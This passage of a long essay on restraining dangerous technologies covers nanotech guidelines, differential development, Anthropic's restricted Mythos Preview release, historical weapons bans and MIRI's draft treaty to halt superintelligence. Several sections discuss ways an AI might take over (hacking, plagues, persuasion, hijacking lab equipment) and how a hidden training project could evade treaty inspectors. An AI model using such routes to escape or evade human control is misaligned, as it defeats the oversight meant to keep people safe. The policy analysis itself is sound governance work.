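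Under the June 2000 version of the Foresight Institute's guidelines, designers had two main ways to keep machines from reproducing in nature. They could make each machine depend on an artificial "vitamin" not found there, so that an escaped machine would soon run out and stop. Or they could leave the building instructions out of the machine and broadcast them from a central source, which the operator could switch off. If a machine did carry its own blueprint, designers were to encrypt it so that any copying error would scramble the entire blueprint. This would prevent the machines from evolving as bacteria do, through copying errors that happen to be harmless or useful.

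These rules would place little burden on developers. Jacobstein (2006) explains in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that a nanotechnological factory would not need free-living replicators. Specialised machines, fixed in place like the robots on an assembly line, could make the same products, and a machine removed from the line would do nothing. Fine-grained relinquishment works best in cases like this, where the technology's value does not depend on the dangerous capability.

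Jacobstein conceded that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get round most such rules, so he also wanted monitoring and an "immune system" of defensive machines. He accepted that someone might turn this system against what it protected. Joy had rejected shields because of this danger, but Jacobstein thought engineers could reduce it with redundant layers of security. Nobody has built these replicators, so neither the rules nor the defences have been tested in practice.

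### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005 Joy and Kurzweil agreed that scientists should withhold the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people. Researchers had reconstructed the virus, and the US government had put its full genome in a public database. Kurzweil and Joy (2005), in *A recipe for destruction*, called this "extremely foolish" in the *New York Times*.

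They considered the genome more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb, partly because, as Joy had argued before, making a virus requires no rare materials. They also thought a bomb in a modern city might kill a million people, while a contagious and deadly virus could kill tens of millions.

Kurzweil and Joy suggested that researchers could publish particular findings about the influenza virus, such as a mutation that helps to explain why it was so virulent, and share the full sequence only with colleagues who gave suitable security assurances. They did not ask scientists to stop studying influenza. They also called for international agreements to limit such publications, and for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses. Each had moved some way towards the other's position. Joy had written in 2000 that defences against genetic threats would come too late, but he now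 wanted a crash programme to build them, and Kurzweil was asking scientists to restrict knowledge.

Supporters of publication replied that the research would help scientists around the world detect and resist future pandemics, so secrecy could weaken the defences that Joy and Kurzweil wanted. Secrecy also has to come before publication. Joy and Kurzweil admitted that trying to "un-publish" the genome was like gathering horses back into the barn.

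### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Even if people cannot prevent a technology, they may be able to change which technologies arrive before it. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom named this policy differential technological development and defined it as trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

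Bostrom thought that probably nobody could prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a few violations do little damage, but a single breach of a ban on nanomachines that reproduce in the wild could be fatal. Governments and funders can still affect how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which one comes first. In biology, Bostrom wanted them to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

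Suppose that at the present pace a small group will be able to engineer a deadly virus in ten years, but manufacturers will need fifteen years to learn how to produce a vaccine against any new virus within weeks. The world will be exposed for five years. If extra funding brings the vaccines forward by three years, and controls on DNA synthesis delay the virus by two, the gap closes even though nobody has prevented either technology. This partly answers More and Reynolds's objection to imperfect bans, because a restriction that will eventually fail can still be worthwhile if a defence will be ready by then.

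In Bostrom's version, other states could use force as a last resort against a country that refused to regulate assemblers before defences against them existed. He also listed surveillance among the technologies worth speeding up. A libertarian could support the vaccines but reject both the force and the surveillance.

The right order also depends on forecasts. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence early, because it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period between the first harmful nanomachines and the defences against them. He thought humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually anyway. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's belief that the first superintelligence would kill everyone could apply the same principle and conclude that it should come last.

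For some technologies, building defences first may not help. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group cause a catastrophe. How dangerous such instructions are depends partly on what people have already built, just as long-range missiles matter less to a country that already has an effective shield. But Nielsen thinks there may also be "dominant" recipes that nobody could easily defend against, whatever had been built first. Society could then protect itself only by suppressing the research that leads to them, a possibility Bostrom had explored in his vulnerable world hypothesis.

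### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned differential development into a programme more attractive to libertarians. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he called it "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential and "acc" stands for acceleration. The name resembles "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a movement to speed up technological progress in general.

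Buterin sympathised with much of e/acc. He thought that the FDA was far too slow to approve medicines and that even a decade's delay to technology could be extremely harmful. But he did not expect the pursuit of profit to reliably lead inventors to the technologies that make people safer. He also feared concentrated power. In online polls, he asked whether people would rather see a dangerous technology monopolised or delayed by ten years, and they overwhelmingly chose delay, whoever the monopolist was. His followers are not a cross-section of the public, but the result suggests that many technology enthusiasts fear a monopoly more than a delay.

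Buterin argues that free societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easy, people need a strong protector, who may then rule them. He thinks mountains helped Switzerland to survive while leaving most power with its cantons, and he wants inventions to give other societies similar protection. Governments have less reason to punish those who spread a disease if people can make vaccines quickly, and the police have less reason to invade privacy in pursuit of hackers if computers are secure. Libertarians can therefore support these defences as a way to avoid coercion later.

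Buterin (2025) illustrates this in *d/acc* with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Filters and ventilation already slow the spread of viruses indoors, and pocket testers can detect the new one in the air. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Each infected person then passes the virus to fewer than one other person on average, so the outbreak dies out within two months without any government order.

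The story depends on people having installed the filters beforehand. A filter protects visitors as well as the person who bought it, so people tend to buy too few. Buterin accepts that markets underfund such defences. He proposes ways for large groups to divide money among useful projects without a central planner, but someone still has to provide the money.

AI safety researchers raised the more urgent objection that defences might take decades, whereas AGI could be three years away and superintelligence another three. Buterin found this the most convincing criticism of his original essay, and in 2025 he set out how he would also slow dangerous work. He would begin with liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. For example, a laboratory with poor security would have to pay if an AI took over its machines and used them to cause a disaster, so it would have a reason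 to secure them.

If liability were not enough, Buterin would give industrial chips a mechanism for pausing AI. The chips would stop working unless they received signatures every week from three international bodies. By withholding its signature, any one of these bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two while people prepared. The same signatures would authorise every chip, so no government could quietly exempt its army.

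This plan fits awkwardly with decentralisation, since it gives three institutions a switch for most of the world's AI. Buterin regarded both liability and the switch as temporary measures. He expected that anything people could do on a supercomputer would probably be possible on a laptop five years later, so the defences would have to be ready by then.

### Separating useful AI capabilities from dangerous ones

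Fine-grained relinquishment is easiest when developers can remove a dangerous capability and keep the rest. Claude Mythos Preview, a model the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, made this look very difficult. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

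Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to hack. The company described the skill as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" in a post that Rathod (2026) quotes. Someone who understands a program well enough to fix a flaw can often see how to exploit it. Nanotechnologists could give up free-living replicators because their factories did not need them, but a model that writes excellent software will probably also be good at attacking it.

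A developer can still try to block harmful requests, but in June 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other company had safeguards robust enough for a general release of a model with these abilities. A filter that stops criminals may also stop defenders, who often need to simulate an attack to find their own weaknesses.

Anthropic therefore restricted who could use Mythos Preview instead of trying to separate its capabilities. It withheld the model from the public and gave it to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised them up to $100 million in free use. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn separate flaws into complete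 attacks. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026), the independent developer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary.

This was a small-scale attempt at differential development, in which defenders received a powerful tool before attackers did. It also brought two of Buterin's aims, favouring defence and spreading power, into conflict. One company decided who could have the best defence, and many of the first recipients were very large firms. Releasing the model to everyone would have spread power more widely, but criminals would have had access too.

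Anthropic later widened access, adding about 150 organisations in June, many in fields such as power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October it introduced three levels of access for qualifying security professionals, with fewer automatic blocks on how they could use its models.

### Whether defence can outpace attack

The models' ability to attack improved quickly. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks in controlled tests, whereas two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. A month after the launch, the institute tested a newer version on two simulated networks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the model completed one network in six of ten attempts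 and the other, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

Repairs were slower than discovery, and finding a flaw protects nobody until a programmer writes a fix and users install it. Openwall (2026) quotes figures showing that by 22 May 2026 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 repairs, or about 6%. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) called the shortage of patches "weird" and criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust it while withholding the details.

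The figure is low partly because little time had passed. Software developers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and Anthropic had announced the project less than seven weeks earlier. But Anthropic also said that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck, and some programmers who maintain open-source software had asked the company to slow down.

Defenders had little time to catch up. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. The value of the head start therefore depends on how many repairs reach users in that time. AI can help by writing patches and checking new programs before anyone uses them. In the long run this could favour defenders, who can search their own code first and leave fewer flaws for attackers.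 Until then an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, and a hospital with old equipment may stay exposed long after a fix exists.

Biological defence is even harder than cyber defence, because a company can send a software patch to millions of computers in hours, but a vaccine takes time to test, manufacture and give to people.

Buterin lists three ways an AI might take over the world: hacking computers, creating a plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another. Better defences against each would also help against human attackers, so they are worth building even if no AI ever turns hostile. But Joy's objection to shields applies to a model like Mythos, which can attack the networks it helps to defend. If people relied on a superintelligence for protection and it turned against them, or if it found a fourth way that nobody had prepared for, these defences might delay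 it only briefly.

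## Can a ban on a useful technology hold?

If defences would delay a hostile superintelligence only briefly, safety depends largely on whether governments could stop anyone from building one. More and Hughes both doubted that people would ever give up technologies as useful as the ones Joy feared. Governments and scientists have nevertheless agreed to several bans and moratoria, though these usually covered one use of a technology and left related work legal.

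| Restriction | Forbidden | Still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | New countries acquiring nuclear weapons | Nuclear power, under inspection |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Developing, making or keeping germ weapons | Research on germs for vaccines and other peaceful purposes |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium (1974–75) | A few kinds of gene-splicing experiment | Other genetic research |
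| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Making, keeping or using chemical weapons | Industrial use of the same chemicals |
| National bans on reproductive cloning (mostly since 1997) | Creating a cloned child | In some countries, cloning embryos for research |
| National bans on heritable genome editing | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Gene therapy for existing patients |
| Scientists' call on mirror life (2024) | Creating mirror bacteria | Work on mirror molecules, for example as medicines |

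### Joy and Hughes on biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it. Joy calls this a "shining example of relinquishment". In his account, the Americans realised that such weapons took enormous effort to create but would then be easy to copy, so their research might end up arming terrorists and rogue states. The United States also gave up little, because it had nuclear weapons, and germs act slowly and can infect the side that releases them.

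Hughes points out that after the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the Soviet Union and several other signatories secretly expanded their biological weapons programmes. Soviet scientists explored combinations of anthrax, smallpox, plague and Ebola. The convention had no inspectors, so outsiders learned of the Soviet breach from an accident and from defectors. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet laboratory, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the scale of the programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

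Diplomats then tried to add spot inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Developing countries wanted help with peaceful biotechnology in return. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected the inspection plan because it wanted to protect companies' secrets and American biodefence research. The United States remains a member of the convention, although Hughes writes that it left that year.

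Joy is judging Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons, while Hughes is judging the treaty that banned them. Nixon's decision made sense whether or not the Soviet Union followed, because germ weapons added little to American security. The treaty was meant to bind the Soviet Union too, and for about two decades it failed to do so. The world survived that failure because the Soviet Union never used its new weapons in a war. If Yudkowsky is right, a ban on superintelligence would leave no room for such a failure, since a single successful project would itself be the disaster. Nixon's decision is more encouraging for prohibitionists, because a government that expected superintelligence to kill its makers would have a reason not to build it even if it distrusted its rivals.

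### Chemical and nuclear weapons

Armies had found gas awkward to use against soldiers with masks, so they gave up little by accepting the Chemical Weapons Convention. But industry needs many of the ingredients, so the convention bans the weapons and sends inspectors to ordinary chemical plants as well as military sites. Scher and colleagues count 97 declared weapons factories, most of which members have verifiably destroyed. By July 2023 members had also destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

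Inspectors can identify a country that violates a ban, but they cannot punish it. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over its declared stockpile. International investigators later found that its air force had since used sarin and chlorine, but Russia blocked the United Nations Security Council from punishing Syria.

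Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because many governments have badly wanted them. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons could still build reactors if they accepted inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency now monitors more than 700 facilities with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. American military alliances also helped limit the spread, because they gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less need for a bomb of their own.

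The treaty has not stopped every country from getting nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel built them without ever joining. North Korea joined, withdrew and tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions did not make it stop. Hughes blames such failures on the United Nations, which could not apply enough economic and military pressure. Countries have sometimes acted without the UN, as when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The ban has slowed the spread of a coveted technology for more than half a century, but it has needed inspections, sanctions and occasional violence.

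The United States and Russia also limited their own arsenals. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) is perhaps the closest precedent for a treaty on AI, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). It had a 15-year term, and either side could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. A month before its eventual successor, New START, was due to expire, the two countries extended it by five years, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The United States had already left a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 because it believed Russia was cheating. Hughes adds that even in the 1990s, neither country would accept inspections "anytime, anywhere".

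### Restraint in biology

Scientists kept to the recombinant DNA moratorium without inspectors, even though it applied to very useful work. But it lasted only about seven months, until the Asilomar conference, and covered only a few kinds of experiment, such as giving bacteria new toxin genes. The guidelines that replaced it banned only the most dangerous experiments.

Some biologists broke the later rules. In 1977 a journalist revealed that a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene had used a piece of carrier DNA before the National Institutes of Health had certified it. The team had already destroyed the material. The breach came within about a year of the rules, at the first sign of a valuable product, which suggests that goodwill alone might not have sustained a much longer halt.

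Bans on human reproductive cloning have had an easier test because few people want the procedure. Dolly the sheep, whose birth Scottish scientists announced in 1997, was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and infertile couples have safer ways to have children. Dozens of countries banned human reproductive cloning after the announcement, although the United States has no federal law against it and the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby but never offered proof. A DNA test could expose a clone, but somebody would first have to suspect one.

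Heritable genome editing is more tempting, because parents could in principle spare their descendants a disease. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a third child followed. Chinese guidelines already forbade this but set no clear criminal penalty. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. A journalist had found the project in a register of clinical trials, and He Jiankui wanted credit for it. A clinic that wanted secrecy might have escaped notice. Screening reduces the demand for editing, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead.

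The call not to create mirror life came at an earlier stage of the technology than any of these bans. Many molecules in living things are left- or right-handed, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that few natural predators could digest it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants. Some had been working towards mirror cells themselves. They thought the first was at least a decade away and asked funders not to support attempts to make one unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. Funders and researchers give up little by complying while nobody can make a mirror cell, so the request has not yet been seriously tested.

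### What makes a ban last

Bans have lasted best where people gave up little, either because the technology was of limited use or because they had a good substitute. Bans also hold better when outsiders can detect violations, and governments have sometimes limited a ban to what they could detect. As Scher and colleagues note, the 1963 test-ban treaty left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect.

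A ban on a useful technology can hold for a time if violations are easy to see. Battleships were among the most prized weapons of their day, but they were hard to hide, and the leading naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The treaty held for about 14 years, until Japan left because it wanted a larger fleet.

These lessons come from very few cases, and those cases are unrepresentative. Governments mostly agree to ban things they do not much want, so the success of past bans probably overstates the chance of banning something valuable. Some apparent successes may also be undetected failures. The Biological Weapons Convention might still look like a success if the Sverdlovsk plant had not leaked and nobody had defected. There is also a bias in the other direction, because successes are easy to miss when people abandon a technology so early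 that it leaves little history. Scher and colleagues say their precedents show that similar measures are feasible, but do not show that they would work for AI.

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that American governments strictly regulate dozens of industries, and that every state requires hairdressers to pass a licensing exam. These examples show that governments can hold back even useful and harmless work. But these rules apply within one country, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to work in every country able to build it. When American companies stopped ordering reactors, France and later China kept building them.

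### Chips, algorithms and downloadable models

Advanced AI is a poor candidate for a ban if usefulness is the main obstacle, but a better one if visibility matters more, because training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips from a handful of suppliers. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan made about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML of the Netherlands made the machines that print them. Two or three firms dominated the supply of the fast memory that the chips need. With so few factories to watch, inspectors could monitor them fairly easily.

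China is trying to build its own supply chain. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that it was probably "many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent has an interest in saying so because the claim supports American export controls.

Smuggling has already weakened those controls. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, into China. Because that range is so wide, inspectors would not know how many chips they were looking for.

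Better algorithms, whose publication Yudkowsky and Soares want to outlaw, are a more serious threat to a ban. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation required to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a project that now needs 1,600 chips would need 16 in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, may have cut the requirement about sevenfold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a related danger, distributed training, in which developers spread one project across many sites, leaving no single large facility for inspectors to find.

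No treaty could recall models that people have already downloaded. Developers of "open-weight" models publish the numbers that make them work, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify them. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Companies may have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between open-weight models and the most advanced ones could be larger.

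An AI ban that began now would leave the public with permanent copies of models nearly as good as the best on sale. This matters less if only much stronger systems are dangerous, but with every month of delay, people would have more capable models to keep after a later ban.

### MIRI's draft treaty

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft under which the United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. The two countries would form an executive council that acts only by consensus, and a technical body under it would run inspections and adjust the limits. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

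The main limit is on training, measured by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers must submit their code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal, apart from exceptions that the technical body may grant for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

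The upper limit is deliberately low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that much computation to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They also set a lower limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models, since people will still have the ones they downloaded. Unauthorised training above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what a developer intended.

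The draft would require owners to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and countries outside the coalition would generally be unable to buy them. The draft would also forbid research into more efficient general-purpose AI and better AI chips.

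Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, if sanctions and diplomacy failed and there was credible evidence that a country or group was trying to build superintelligence, members could sabotage, seize or bomb its equipment. They could not use this as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would first have to send away or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues found no withdrawal rule this strict in earlier treaties, and they concede that North Korea's departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how hard it would be to enforce.

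### What inspectors would and would not detect

Large data centres are difficult to hide because they need substations and heavy power lines and give off heat that satellites can detect. A government might disguise one as another site that uses a lot of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter, so inspectors might have to visit every smelter. Smaller groups of chips are harder to find, but they take longer to complete a forbidden amount of training.

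| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How easily inspectors could find them |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Easily |
| 10,000 | About a day | Probably easily |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Perhaps with great difficulty |
| 16 | 2 years | With great difficulty |

The treaty is weakest in the middle of this range. A hidden group of several hundred chips could exceed the limit within weeks, and sales records, informants and police work might not reveal it in time. A single run just over the limit would probably not produce a superintelligence, since companies have already trained larger models. The greater danger is that a hidden project would combine such runs with better algorithms. If efficiency keeps improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, in four years 16 chips could do in about a week what takes them two years today, and the treaty would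 then depend on its research ban.

That ban would be much harder to verify than the limits on chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview them, track their job changes, place auditors in their organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Relying on informants is sensible, since Pasechnik's defection brought the Soviet germ programme to light, but he defected 17 years after the convention opened for signature. The draft's supporters also accept that a few people developing a different approach to AI on ordinary computers might go unnoticed.

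Inspectors would also find it easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check what people are doing with an old one. Someone could use a permitted model for forbidden research. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues did not think existing models were clearly capable enough for this to matter much. That judgement is less secure now that AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies.

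The rule for surprise inspections in MIRI's draft has a more basic flaw, because the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself. Any member could request an inspection, and the country concerned would have to open the site within 24 hours, but only if the executive council agreed by consensus. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, because an inspection requested by one member goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote against it. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would each have to rely on their own spies and on the inspectors already stationed at the other's declared sites. If either country's spies found a secret project, that country would have to choose between tolerating the project and attacking a nuclear-armed state.

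### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

In May, after President Trump visited Beijing, China confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). When President Xi visited Washington in September, the governments agreed to hold the next round by November and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence". Trump uses that term for all AI, so the dialogue is not specifically about the technology that MIRI wants to ban.

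Trump ruled out a slowdown at the time, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). If he believes that, a mutual halt would look to him like giving up an advantage. Raschka's figure for Kimi suggests a much smaller lead, at least among models the public can use.

In November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. Xi said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will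 Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that neither the content nor a timetable was public.

Scher and colleagues imagine countries adopting their treaty in stages, beginning with joint declarations and secure lines of communication. The 2026 agreements resemble those early steps. They don't include the limits on training, register of chips or inspections that would make a ban enforceable.

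Competition over chips may make those later stages harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said China was ordering few of the less advanced chips it could still buy, as it tried to develop its own. If China succeeds, inspectors will have to watch a second supply chain, in one of the two countries that could veto a surprise inspection.

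## Who must prove what when the harm could be final

Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept surprise inspections unless it believes that superintelligence is dangerous. Nobody has proved that it would be dangerous or that it would be safe. With so little evidence, the outcome depends on whether developers or their critics bear the burden of proof.

### Tegmark and Ball on superintelligence

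In 2025 Max Tegmark of FLI debated this choice with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Shapira asked them whether governments should adopt the prohibition in the Superintelligence Statement.

Tegmark wanted AI to be regulated like medicines. A drug company measures the benefits and side effects of a new drug, and independent experts with no financial stake decide whether to approve it. The developer of a very powerful AI system would have to show that it would not help terrorists make biological weapons and that people could keep it under control. Tegmark thought a law could list the unacceptable harms without defining superintelligence. His model was nuclear power. By his account, a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building.

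Ball replied that Tegmark was describing a licensing regime, not a ban, and that regulators rarely ask anyone to prove a negative. Aviation officials check many narrow claims, such as whether the metal in a turbine blade meets a technical standard, rather than making a manufacturer prove that a plane will never crash. Ball doubted that anyone could list such claims for a system that does almost everything. Tegmark answered that a company could give an overall figure, such as the average number of flight hours before a failure. But engineers can estimate that figure from past flights and failures, and nobody has such a record for superintelligence.

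Ball also expected officials to consider harms other than catastrophes. He would not worry much about the results if the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he thought a panel that included trade unions might block a useful model because it threatened jobs. Tegmark agreed that this could happen, and said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that a model would not overthrow the American government.

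Ball also argued that researchers cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, so a ban like the Statement's could prevent them from gathering the evidence needed to lift it. If governments made an exception for one approved group, that group would have a monopoly. Researchers could still study weaker systems during a ban, but if Yudkowsky is right that lessons from those systems may not carry over to superintelligence, the scientific consensus that the Statement requires might never form.

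Ball would put a "high burden of proof" on anyone who proposes a top-down regulatory system. He wanted standards for AI to develop from experience and lawsuits over a decade or more. But he accepted that liability works badly against the largest disasters, and in government he had worked on rules for screening synthetic DNA orders, meant to keep anyone from making an engineered plague. Tegmark thought that learning from mistakes had worked well for fire and cars. He rejected it only for technologies such as hydrogen bombs and superintelligence, where one mistake would be too many.

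They disagreed more about forecasts than about principles. Ball put the chance that AI would take over the world and kill large numbers of people at 0.01% "or something like that". Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments imposed no safety standards. Shapira thought their policies followed from these numbers. If everyone accepted Tegmark's figure, he could meet even the high burden of proof that Ball sets. That burden matters most when neither side can persuade the other, as is the case now.

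The burden of proof also affects how much people learn. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out that requiring a company to show safety gives it a reason to investigate dangers. Without that duty, the company may avoid looking, because any dangers it finds could lead to restrictions. The article adds that lawmakers can divide the burden. Critics would first have to offer some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and the developer would then have to supply information about the product to get approval.

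### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein rejects the strong precautionary principle because he thinks it forbids every option, including doing nothing. In an article for the Cato Institute, he used the example of arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, a lax limit might cause more than 100 deaths a year, so the principle seems to require a stricter one. But a stricter limit could also cause deaths if it made treated water so expensive that some families turned to private wells containing more arsenic. A principle that treats every possible threat to health as a reason to stop would therefore forbid the government from either keeping the old limit or tightening it.

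Superintelligence presents the same difficulty, because building it might kill everyone and halting it might leave people to die of diseases it could have cured. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational project at the University of Texas, concludes that the precautionary principle is little help with AI because nobody can yet say whether the harms or the lost benefits would be greater.

Sunstein attributes the appeal of the precautionary principle to how people think about risk. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so a drug's side effects trouble them more than the lives it might have saved. They also tend to believe that nature is harmless, fear terrible outcomes without considering how likely they are, and overlook the side effects of regulation.

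These biases can also make people too relaxed. Sunstein notes that the public worries about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, but pays little attention to heat waves. Nobody can remember a human extinction, so people may worry about it too little.

The paralysis comes from applying the precautionary principle to every threat, however small or speculative. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Steel avoids it with a consistency requirement, under which a version of the principle may recommend a precaution only if that version would not also forbid it. For example, a rule that covered only credible threats to civilisation could justify a five-year halt to AI, unless the halt itself credibly threatened civilisation.

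Sunstein later proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for dangers so uncertain that nobody can assign them probabilities. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies it to AI and concludes that governments would be justified in regulating the existential risk without conclusive evidence. That conclusion leaves open whether they should license the technology or ban it.

### When to plan for the worst case

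The philosopher Stephen Gardiner starts from maximin, a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule is too cautious on its own. Suppose option A is worth 7 in one scenario and 6 in another, while option B is worth 15 and 5. Maximin selects A, because its worst outcome is 6 and B's is 5. But if the first scenario has a 99% chance, B is worth 14.9 on average and A only 6.99.

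Gardiner would therefore use maximin only under four conditions, which he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. nobody can reliably estimate how likely the outcomes are;
2. the people choosing care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
3. the other options could have unacceptable results;
4. the feared outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner compares this to buying insurance. A family gives up a little money it will hardly miss to avoid being left with nothing after a fire.

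Superintelligence fits some of these conditions well. Estimates that run from 0.01% to over 90% are hardly reliable, and extinction is plainly unacceptable. The condition about gains is more difficult. Someone who would be content with today's medicine and Aguirre's Tool AI might care little about what superintelligence could add. But More cares about it a great deal because he hopes advanced AI will help to end ageing, and a patient with an incurable disease might too. Both could accept Gardiner's rule and still say it does not apply to them.

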